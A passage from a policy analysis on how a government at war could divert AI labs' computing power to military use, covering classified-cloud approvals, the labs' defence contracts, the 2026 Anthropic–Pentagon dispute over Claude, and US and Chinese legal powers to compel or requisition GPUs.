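An army would split a large cluster into many small ones to train its drones' tiny models. At the speeds Zand and colleagues measured, eight B200s could train ResNet-50 on a million pictures, with 90 passes through the set, in 74 minutes, while eight B300s would need 3.7 hours. In both cases, collecting and labelling pictures from the front would take longer than the training.

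The brand of chip also matters. Anthropic's models already run on several kinds, but image programs the army had written for Nvidia's chips would need adapting to run on Google's or Amazon's.

Some AI chips are very poorly suited to physics simulation. To predict how a warhead explodes or how air flows around a missile, a program repeats a calculation millions of times, and small rounding errors can grow until the answer is useless, so such programs often use 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. AI models work well with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, so Nvidia has designed its recent chips mainly for those. The figures below come from Zand and colleagues and from TechBriefly's *Nvidia Rubin GPUs 200 teraFLOPS FP64 from software emulation* (2026).

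| Nvidia chip | 64-bit operations a second, in trillions |
|---|---|
| H100 | 34 |
| B200 | 37 |
| B300 | 1.25 |
| Rubin, the newest | 33 |

Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials, ran its main step 16 times slower on a B300 than on a B200. Zand and colleagues say no software update will change the B300's low 64-bit speed. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that programmers can work around it by building each 64-bit calculation out of many 8-bit ones, which would cover most kinds of simulation once the software was written. Nvidia offers a similar method for Rubin and says it reaches up to 200 trillion operations a second, though its competitor AMD doubts that the method works well in real applications. Whether it does would probably matter little to the AI labs in a war, because weapons scientists have their own supercomputers and would have little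 reason to take a lab's B300s and rewrite their programs to suit them. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has chosen a Rubin-based machine for its next supercomputer, according to NVIDIA (2026).

### Permission to handle secrets

The Pentagon sorts cloud computing by how sensitive the data is. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the GenAI.mil platform started at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 covers information up to secret. Level 7 is for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

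The step from Level 5 to Level 6 is large because every site that holds secret data must give it dedicated equipment, as Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* explains. The army would need its own servers, and probably a separate hall, so it could not run secret work in the gaps between a lab's experiments. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503* lists two further standards for intelligence data, one for the computer system and another for the building. The staff who maintain the machines also need security clearances, which usually take months, and many of a lab's engineers are foreigners who might not get one.

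Software needs its own approval even in an approved building. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of how the US military approves software, explains that each approval covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology for a particular mission. The same program needs a new approval if another unit wants to use it for something else. Handling raw intelligence generally requires a second approval from the intelligence agencies. Translating intercepted radio traffic, which the general wanted GPUs for, would therefore be one of the hardest jobs to move to a commercial cluster.

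Carroll found no consistent government figures on how long approval takes, so the average is unknown. One firm's survey of 20 projects found that they took up to 36 months. The approving official for at least one Pentagon programme had a backlog of more than a year. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that the rules for classified work often add 18 to 24 months, and that its partners can cut the preparation from over a year to a few months. AWS sells that help, so it has reason to emphasise both the delay and the time saved. According to an older ExecutiveGov report, the Pentagon's own cloud assessment usually takes three months, but a company must first have something ready to assess. Most of these figures are for software or cloud services, and rebuilding a training hall to hold classified data could add construction time.

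There are faster routes to approval. Edwards (2019) reported in *Pentagon Issues 90 Day Impact Level 6 Accreditation to Microsoft Azure* that in December 2019 the Pentagon let Microsoft's Azure cloud hold secret data for 90 days so that officials could run pilot projects before considering a longer approval. A government could also use a design that has already been approved. Palmer (2025) announced that an isolated version of Google's cloud, and a self-contained appliance that runs it, had approval for secret data. Carroll notes that software built for a platform with prior approval can inherit more than 80% of the security measures it needs. Claims of "ATO in a day" (authorization to operate) come from programmes like these, which had done most of the work beforehand.

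Officials already have orders to speed up approvals. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told staff to weigh the risks of approvals as if the country were at war. It also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Approval itself rests on a statute, so the board can shorten the paperwork but presumably can't abolish the decision. Still, the decision can be quick. Carroll reports that some assessments are physical inspections and others are verbal approvals by telephone. Officials are slow partly because they may be blamed for a leak but not for a delay, and a war would change that. A government that needs computing badly enough will also put very sensitive material on a company's machines, as Israel's military did when it used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe intercepted phone calls.

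### Moving the data and protecting the site

A lab's engineers install updates and watch for faults over the internet, but secret networks have no ordinary connection to it. Files have to pass through an approved gateway, such as the Microsoft service described in *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret* (Foster, 2023). A large archive also takes time to move. The 13.6 petabytes that Israel's military kept on Microsoft's servers would take almost 13 days to copy over a 100-gigabit line and about four months over a 10-gigabit one, so sending the data on hard drives by lorry might be quicker.

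A remote cluster is more useful to a headquarters than to a platoon, because an enemy can jam radio links and cut cables. Computers near the front have to be small and rugged and use little power, according to Military Aerospace's *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing*. A server from a training cluster would therefore be of little use there. The cluster could still train a drone's model and send it to the front. A 100-megabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a slow satellite link of one megabit a second.

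Big training sites are also hard to hide. The 77,000 GPUs in the earlier estimate for military agents would draw about 77 megawatts, or about 7% of the power available at Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site. An army could fit all of that work into one site, but a single attack could then stop everything. Inference doesn't need one big cluster, so the army would be safer putting a few thousand GPUs at each of twenty sites. Putting targeting work next to a frontier training run would also give the enemy another reason to attack the site, and the lab could lose far more GPUs than it had lent.

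### Days, months and a year

The table is a rough judgement from these timescales, on the assumption that the government and the companies cooperate.

| Time after the decision | What could switch | What would hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Unclassified work, such as searching open-source software for flaws, analysing commercial satellite pictures, planning supplies and training drone models | User accounts, software settings, moving data |
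| One to six months | Secret work on GPUs moved into approved buildings, or in a single hall under a temporary approval | Spare power and cooling, cleared staff, isolated networks |
| About a year | Large parts of a training site for secret work and some intelligence work | Construction, the intelligence agencies' separate approval |

Companies that already run secret clouds would probably add GPUs there before anyone tried to convert a training hall. But the buildings that house those clouds have limited power and cooling, so they might fit a few thousand more GPUs but not 77,000. The government sites that Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for could eventually hold more.

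In the earlier break-even example, research that needed 24 months lost its GPUs only if conversion took less than about five months. Conversion for unclassified work would easily be that fast. Conversion for secret work might be fast enough with a temporary approval, but not if it took the 18 to 24 months that AWS describes.

Returning the GPUs would also get harder over time. A lab could resume training within hours if the army had used its cluster only for unclassified work. After a year of intelligence work, staff would have to wipe or destroy the storage, reconnect the network and get official permission to release the machines, and by then the lab might prefer new chips.

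## Defence contracts as a route to wartime conversion

A lab that already works for the armed forces would need less preparation to take on war work than one that doesn't. Some of its staff have clearances, its models have passed some of the military's checks, and officials can enlarge an existing contract faster than they can write a new one. Most of the leading American labs now work for the armed forces. Hardly any did at the end of 2023, when OpenAI and Meta still banned military uses of their models.

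### How the labs became military suppliers

Google was the Pentagon's main industrial partner when Maven began in 2017. It withdrew a year later after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). Google then promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. On 4 November that year, Meta let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, which anyone could download but whose terms had forbidden military use. Three days later, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon servers approved for secret data. In December, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, which makes drones and air defences, on systems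 that detect and stop hostile drones. Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

The arrangements make different demands on a lab's computing power. An army that has downloaded Llama can run it on its own GPUs without further work from Meta. The agencies used Claude on Amazon's classified servers, which are separate from the clusters where Anthropic trains its models. OpenAI's work with Anduril probably needed engineers more than chips.

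In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes, mainly of AI agents for military and office tasks. Most staff first used the labs' models through the GenAI.mil portal, which opened that December with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, but not Claude. Vincent reports that the new version of ChatGPT helps with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and that one suggested use is filling out travel forms.

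The GenAI.mil portal is still limited. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official also couldn't build agents on the portal or connect other software to it. Other staff have built agents there, so access may vary, but many of the 3 million people the portal is meant for probably can't yet use much computing power through it.

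### What the contracts buy

A typical agreement gives the military access to a model, help from the lab's engineers and a version that can run on government networks. In the public announcements, no lab promised the Pentagon reserved GPUs or first claim on its compute. The full texts are mostly secret, so a priority clause may exist, but the contract sums are too small to pay for much reserved capacity.

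The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it signed the $200 million agreement. The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the government may spend, and actual spending can fall well short of it. Anthropic's agreement spread its ceiling over two years. The table compares these sums with one lab's spending, as estimated earlier, and with the cost of renting the 77,000 GPUs that 100,000 people running agents might need.

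| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| First commitment to OpenAI, June 2025 | $2 million |
| Ceiling of each agreement | $200 million |
| Ceilings of all four agreements | $800 million |
| Renting 77,000 GPUs for a year at $3 an hour | $2 billion |
| Anthropic's compute in 2025 | $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

The full ceiling of one agreement would have paid for about 11 days of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and for less than two days in the third quarter of 2026. If the Pentagon spent all of it on GPUs at $3 an hour, it could run about 7,600 of them for a year. That is about 50 times what Maven needed on its peak day in the Iran war, so the agreements were large enough for the AI the military used. But they would cover only a tenth of the estimate for agents, even if none of the money went to engineers.

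The Pentagon has a larger claim on computing power through its contracts with cloud companies. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud orders worth up to $9 billion through 2028. All four also own chips that frontier labs use. An official who needed 20,000 GPUs quickly could order them from one of these companies without contacting a lab, and a lab could lose computing power as a result, even though it was not a party to the contract.

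### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over how the military could use Claude, not over the amount of computing. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. In January, Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

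The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how an army fights. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said there was a lot of grey area around the two prohibitions, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a company or to find Claude unexpectedly blocking one. The argument for keeping the limits was that surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind. The government can already collect people's social media posts and gun permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), and AI could make it much easier to use such records to target civilians. Anthropic also said it remained committed to national security work.

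Officials threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act or to blacklist it as a danger to the military's supply chain. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that Claude was too risky to use. The government chose the blacklist, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Central Command was still using Claude when the war with Iran began the next day.

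On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work.

Because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In late August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals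 court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would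 probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't seem to have decided yet, so the second designation still stood at the start of December 2026.

A lab refused the government's terms two days before a war began, and the government stopped buying from it. This freed whatever computing power had been serving the Pentagon, the opposite of diverting it to military use. If officials had feared defeat, they might have used the Defense Production Act instead.

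### How hard Claude was to replace

Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, Fortune (2026) reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described "a whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realised how much they depended on one software provider. Google's and OpenAI's models were then available only on unclassified systems. xAI had just signed an agreement for classified work, but Grok might not be an equivalent replacement, according to sources cited in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Amodei promised to help with the transition to avoid disrupting military operations.

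On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days would have run out, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the work in Maven had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had good reason to call the move a success. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they cite date mostly from March, when the move had barely begun.

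Even on Michael's account, the military took more than six months to change suppliers on its secret networks, under a presidential order and partly during a war. Adding a supplier that already has an agreement may be much faster. The Pentagon had an agreement with xAI from July 2025 and a classified one from early 2026, and Grok was helping to choose targets in the first four days of the Iran war.

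The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, took longer to give up Anthropic's models. In June 2026 the agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work, in offensive operations, and about six of the company's engineers were working inside the agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ferreira (2026), *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Other agencies also wanted Mythos but were waiting for the White House to tell them whether they could use it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

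The NSA may have continued using Mythos elsewhere. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, claimed in August that the agency was secretly testing the model on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. This is weak evidence, and the situation since then is unclear. Still, until at least June, the NSA had an urgent use for the model and kept it while the rest of the department was removing Anthropic's products. The six engineers are also one of the few known cases of a frontier lab's staff moving to immediate military work, though they made up roughly one in 800 of its employees.

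### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June, three months after the blacklisting, Trump signed a memorandum that reads in part like a response to the dispute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Michael explained in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind the others.

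Agencies must also use contract clauses or other means to enforce the memorandum's ban on companies disabling or altering military AI without approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, including those companies' work as subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for urgent operations, testing and a few other purposes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects agencies to turn the policies into contract terms.

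One way an agency could meet the rule against a lab switching off its model is to keep a copy on the agency's own machines, as any user of Llama can. The lab couldn't then withdraw the model, and a surge in military use wouldn't use the lab's GPUs. But the government would need enough machines to run it, and labs that guard their models closely might resist.

The alternative is to leave the model on a company's servers and forbid the company to interrupt the service. In peacetime this would be a small burden on a lab. But Maven's peak daily use rose about 45-fold, and a lab short of chips would normally handle such a jump by slowing responses or limiting queries for all users. If a contract counted that as degrading a military system, the lab would have to take the chips from somewhere else. The Pentagon would then have something close to first claim on the lab's compute, even if neither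 side called it that. Whether any contract goes this far will depend on how officials write the clause, including whether it covers new demand or only the service the military already has.

The memorandum also aims to expand the government's own computing. It gave White House officials and the relevant departments 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up a roadmap for giving every national security agency enough advanced computing. The roadmap was to include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing military AI. It doesn't appear to be public, but the memorandum doesn't require publication, so officials may have finished it in secret. Either way, the facilities depend on funding from Congress.

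### Do these ties make diversion easier?

If a major war began soon, the government would probably use its existing defence contracts to divert AI labs' computing power and engineers to military work. Without those contracts, it would have to choose a lab, agree terms, clear staff and approve software before it could use any of the lab's chips for secret work. It has already done much of this with several labs and could start by telephoning them. The buildings approved for secret work would still be full, so labs would probably first give up engineers' time and some GPUs for unclassified work.

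Anthropic might need little persuading to shift computing power to military use. It objected to two uses of its model, but it has never said that it would refuse to supply more computing in an emergency. A company whose staff already work beside military analysts would find it awkward to keep all its GPUs on experiments during a war for national survival. If it moved some GPUs voluntarily, no court case would draw attention to the diversion.

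NSPM-11 could deepen these ties while trying to protect the labs. It directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure their most advanced technology against theft and sabotage, which suits leaders who see frontier AI as a decisive asset. These partnerships may include vetting staff and strengthening the physical and cyber defences of data centres. But a training cluster also needs vetted staff and a guarded site, among other things, before it can handle classified information.

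Having several suppliers has the opposite effect, because it spreads the burden. If four labs shared a demand for 77,000 GPUs equally, each would supply about 19,000, which is 1.1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 and about 3% of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five largest labs, used. The government could also go to whichever lab had chips to spare. But a lab that wanted to protect its research might offer more than it would as the only supplier, because it would know that a rival could replace it, as OpenAI and xAI replaced Anthropic.

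Contracts can also pay for new capacity, in which case the labs may lose nothing. A steady military customer gives a cloud company a reason to build more secure data centres, and the Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal might buy some 370,000 GPUs, nearly five times the estimate for agents. Toh and Mullins also want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain parts of its own AI, particularly the data systems, after decades of outsourcing. They accept that this would be less efficient and cost more at first. It would also give the labs some protection, because a military with its own machines and its own copies of their models would have much less reason to ask for the labs' machines.

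The secure facilities that would provide that insurance still need money, buildings and power, whereas the agreements with the labs are already in force. So for the next year or two, the military's ties to the labs probably make diversion easier, though only on a scale of thousands of GPUs. The contracts made public so far wouldn't let the Pentagon take a training cluster without its owner's consent.

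## What can governments compel?

If a cloud company refused to give up its GPUs in a war, the US government would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in 1950, shortly after North Korea invaded South Korea. Presidents still use it, most recently to rebuild weapon stocks depleted by the Iran war (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, June 2026).

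Title I of the act gives the president two powers. The priorities power applies to individual purchases and lets him make a company accept a defence order and put it ahead of its other orders. The allocations power could reorganise an industry, because it lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires, according to the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*.

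### Rated orders and allocation orders

A rated order is a purchase contract with a priority rating, a delivery date and a statement that the supplier must follow the government's priority rules. Of the two ratings, DX goes ahead of DO, and both go ahead of all unrated orders. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, nearly all of them DO.

A supplier must fill a rated order regardless of the orders it has already accepted, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated one, according to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also requires each supplier to put the rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to fill the order. A cloud company that had to buy GPUs for a rated order would therefore pass the rating on to Nvidia, and Nvidia's other customers would wait, but an American rating doesn't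 bind a chip factory in Taiwan.

A rated order gives the Pentagon priority over other customers but no extra money, so Congress still has to fund the purchase. Under the act, a company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, which is trivial for a cloud company, but the people responsible can also be imprisoned for up to a year.

Allocation orders could go much further. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can use them to make a company reserve capacity for defence, limit its use of a resource, or divert a facility to another purpose. For example, officials could order every cloud company to set aside 5% of its GPUs, or they could forbid training runs above a certain size. Companies must obey such orders without raising their prices, according to eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*.

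Officials must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before they can control its general distribution in the civilian market. They must also find that meeting defence needs any other way would cause appreciable hardship in that market, as the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) explains. GPUs might well pass that test in a major war.

However, the government has little recent practice with allocation. It rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, but has otherwise barely used the power. Dividing up an industry's GPUs would also take people who understand the industry. Schadlow's *Rebooting Defense Production Act* describes the Pentagon's DPA offices as often understaffed and short of the expertise to evaluate many projects.

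### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. The last extension added only ten weeks, and Congress attached it to a stopgap funding bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that at the end of November Congress was discussing another stopgap, which would last until February or March. That bill could extend the DPA again.

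The government would keep some powers during a lapse. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The first covered the whole Gulf War. In January 1991, days before the bombing of Iraq began, President George H. W. Bush signed an order that let officials keep rating military purchases under older statutes. Those statutes cover articles, products and materials but don't mention services, so a lapse might be a bigger problem for obtaining cloud computing than for obtaining shells.

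A House bill would extend the act to September 2031 and let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That condition would hardly matter in a major war, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. The bill's time limit might matter, however. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the government could control the civilian distribution of any material for no more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days, and would need a new law to continue the controls in a longer war.

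### An order for 20,000 GPUs

Suppose the Pentagon sends a cloud company a DX order for 20,000 GPUs for six months. The defence secretary or his deputy would first have to give the programme a DX rating. At $3 per GPU-hour, the order would cost about $263 million, more than the ceiling of any of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the labs.

Suppose also the company has 400,000 GPUs. A frontier lab rents 150,000, other customers rent 150,000, the company uses 90,000 for its own products, and 10,000 are idle. The company can fill half the order with idle GPUs but has to take the other 10,000 from the lab, its other customers or its own products.

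The cloud company would choose whose GPUs to use, because the rating doesn't specify this. It could take them from its own advertising systems, thousands of small customers or the lab, which would then lose about 7% of what it rents from the company. If the company trains models itself, it might be glad to slow a rival. The lab's best protection would be a rated order of its own. If it served the Pentagon under one, it could pass the rating on to the cloud company for the GPUs that this work needed. But a DO rating wouldn't protect those GPUs from a DX order, and the lab's research would have no rating.

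The lab probably couldn't sue the cloud company for breach of contract, because the DPA shields companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order. That protection is one of the few parts of the act that don't expire.

The lab might not get compensation from the government either. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, and a firm called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. But in 1931 the court ruled for a paper mill that lost its water when the government requisitioned the power from Niagara Falls, because the mill owned a right to that water. A lab that buys computing as a service is in much the same position as Omnia, but one that leases a particular building and its servers might have a better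 claim.

The cloud company itself could object on several grounds:

| Objection | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Other customers have already reserved the GPUs | Fails |
| Another buyer would pay more | Fails |
| The GPUs won't be running by the date in the order | The company must offer its earliest possible date |
| The company doesn't sell this service | May succeed, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise |
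| The Pentagon won't accept the company's regular terms | May succeed, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise |

Counsel Stack's *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* gives the rule on dates. The last two grounds come from *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026), a law professor's analysis of the Pentagon's threat to use the DPA in its dispute over Claude. The objection that the company doesn't sell the service could matter a great deal for secret work. If the Pentagon ordered 20,000 GPUs in a building approved for secret data, a company that rents out only GPUs in ordinary buildings could reply that it doesn't offer that service, and the order's rating wouldn't make those buildings approved.

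The Commerce Department's rules also let a company refuse an order for something that it makes or buys only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. This would protect a training cluster that its owner had never rented out. Officials can therefore use priority orders more easily to obtain rented GPUs than a company's private ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Officials would probably need an allocation order to obtain the use of a private cluster.

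### Does the act cover AI?

Computing and access to a model probably count as services under the act. Its definition of services is broad and includes work needed for national defence programmes, and a data centre fits its definition of a facility. Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses priority orders for software and IT services. He considers it well established that the Pentagon could get priority access to the same Claude that other customers use. President Biden had already used another part of the act to make AI companies report on their training, which makes it harder to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all.

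The government could divert GPUs by ordering model access rather than the GPUs themselves. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with a lab for 10 trillion tokens a day, the amount estimated earlier for 100,000 people running agents, the lab would need about 77,000 GPUs to fill it. After cutting off its other customers, the lab would have to take the rest of those GPUs from research.

It is less clear whether the government can make a company supply something it doesn't sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. Baker disagrees. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, he writes that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Similarly, under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, judges doubt that Congress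 meant to grant vast powers through ambiguous words. The court recently used the doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress wrote the DPA so that the president could direct private industry, so some compulsion is clearly lawful.

The lawyers also disagree about whether an order could override a lab's limits on use. The government could argue that Claude without Anthropic's limits would be the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms, and that the allocations power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its product and that it offers no customer a version of Claude without them. The rule against worse terms for rated orders arguably helps Anthropic too, since a limit that applies to every customer doesn't discriminate against the army. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the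 DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocations power slightly favours the government.

The government would have a weaker case if it ordered a lab to retrain its model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The closest precedent dates from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI relied on a law that only fills gaps in courts' powers, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA. But the lab could also claim that its training choices are speech protected by the First Amendment, a question the Supreme Court hasn't settled. These arguments would matter for diversion if the army needed a model adapted to its own data, because that work takes research staff as well as GPUs.

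Courts might not reach a final judgment on any of this during a short war. Rozenshtein expects that a lab would obey under protest, because refusing carries criminal penalties, and ask a judge to temporarily halt the order, which can happen within days. Baker points out that the threat of an order is sometimes enough. Anthropic didn't give in to such a threat in February, but a company might be less willing to refuse if the country were losing a war.

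### Seizing a data centre

The original DPA also let the president requisition property. Congress let that power, in Title II, expire in 1953, but other seizure powers survive. TECO-Westinghouse's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, a manufacturer's copy of an older edition of the priority rules, lists several statutes besides the DPA, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. That section lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces' exclusive use. If a plant's owner refuses or fails to deliver, the government can take over and run the plant, but must pay fair compensation. Another listed statute gives similar powers over manufacturers when the country is at war or war is imminent.

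Congress wrote both with factories in mind, so they would suit a dispute with a GPU maker better than one with a company that rents GPUs out, although a government lawyer might argue that a data centre is a facility and the model's output a product. Another route is the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president take control of wire communication facilities in a war or under threat of one. Nobody has tested whether that includes data centres.

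A president who seized a cluster without relying on any statute would face a legal obstacle in the Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of ammunition, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. On 2 June the court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to do so. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the court, noted that two statutes, including the DPA, allowed seizures under certain conditions, which the government admitted it hadn't met.

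Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. An allocation order for GPUs would fall into the strongest category if judges accepted that the DPA covers it. The legality of an outright seizure would be much more doubtful, since Congress once granted a general requisition power and then let it expire.

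But *Youngstown* might not protect a lab for long. Truman's government controlled the mills for most of the eight weeks before the ruling, and an army could need a large cluster for only eight weeks. Congress can also change the law quickly. It passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after Pearl Harbor, and by the end of March 1942 a second act had strengthened the government's powers to requisition property and allocate materials. In a war for national survival, Congress would probably close the present gaps in the law within weeks or months.

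### China's mobilisation law

The Chinese government has broader powers on paper. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature decides on mobilisation. If the danger is immediate, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. Once mobilisation begins, officials can requisition civilian resources when reserves fall short. The law defines civilian resources as equipment, facilities, sites and other goods that organisations or individuals use for production, services or daily life. That definition plainly covers a data centre, although the law doesn't mention computing power. Officials can also place whole industries under control, including information networks and energy supply.

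Owners must hand over what officials requisition. Officials must return it after use, restore anything they have altered, and compensate the owner for direct economic losses. A lab would probably get nothing for a model released a year late. An American company with a rated order would at least receive its normal price, and it could go to court with some hope of winning.

Requisition also takes preparation, and China has detailed rules for preparing to requisition civilian transport. A 2003 regulation requires officials to register civilian ships, vehicles and aircraft in peacetime, choose the ones the armed forces would need and plan how to refit them. With a similar register of GPUs, the army would know where to find them. Officials may already have much of this information, because the government has been linking data centres across the country into a national computing network since 2022.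 Chinese military writers also see computing power as a source of combat strength in what they call "intelligentised" warfare, so the army has a reason to include GPUs in its mobilisation plans.

China has far fewer chips to requisition, though. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, requisitioning 77,000 GPUs for military use would have taken nearly 4% of China's stock but only about 0.5% of America's. The Chinese government also has no legal power to requisition GPUs that Chinese companies rent abroad. So although China's government has stronger legal powers than America's, using them would be more likely to hurt its own labs.

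### What an order can't get from researchers

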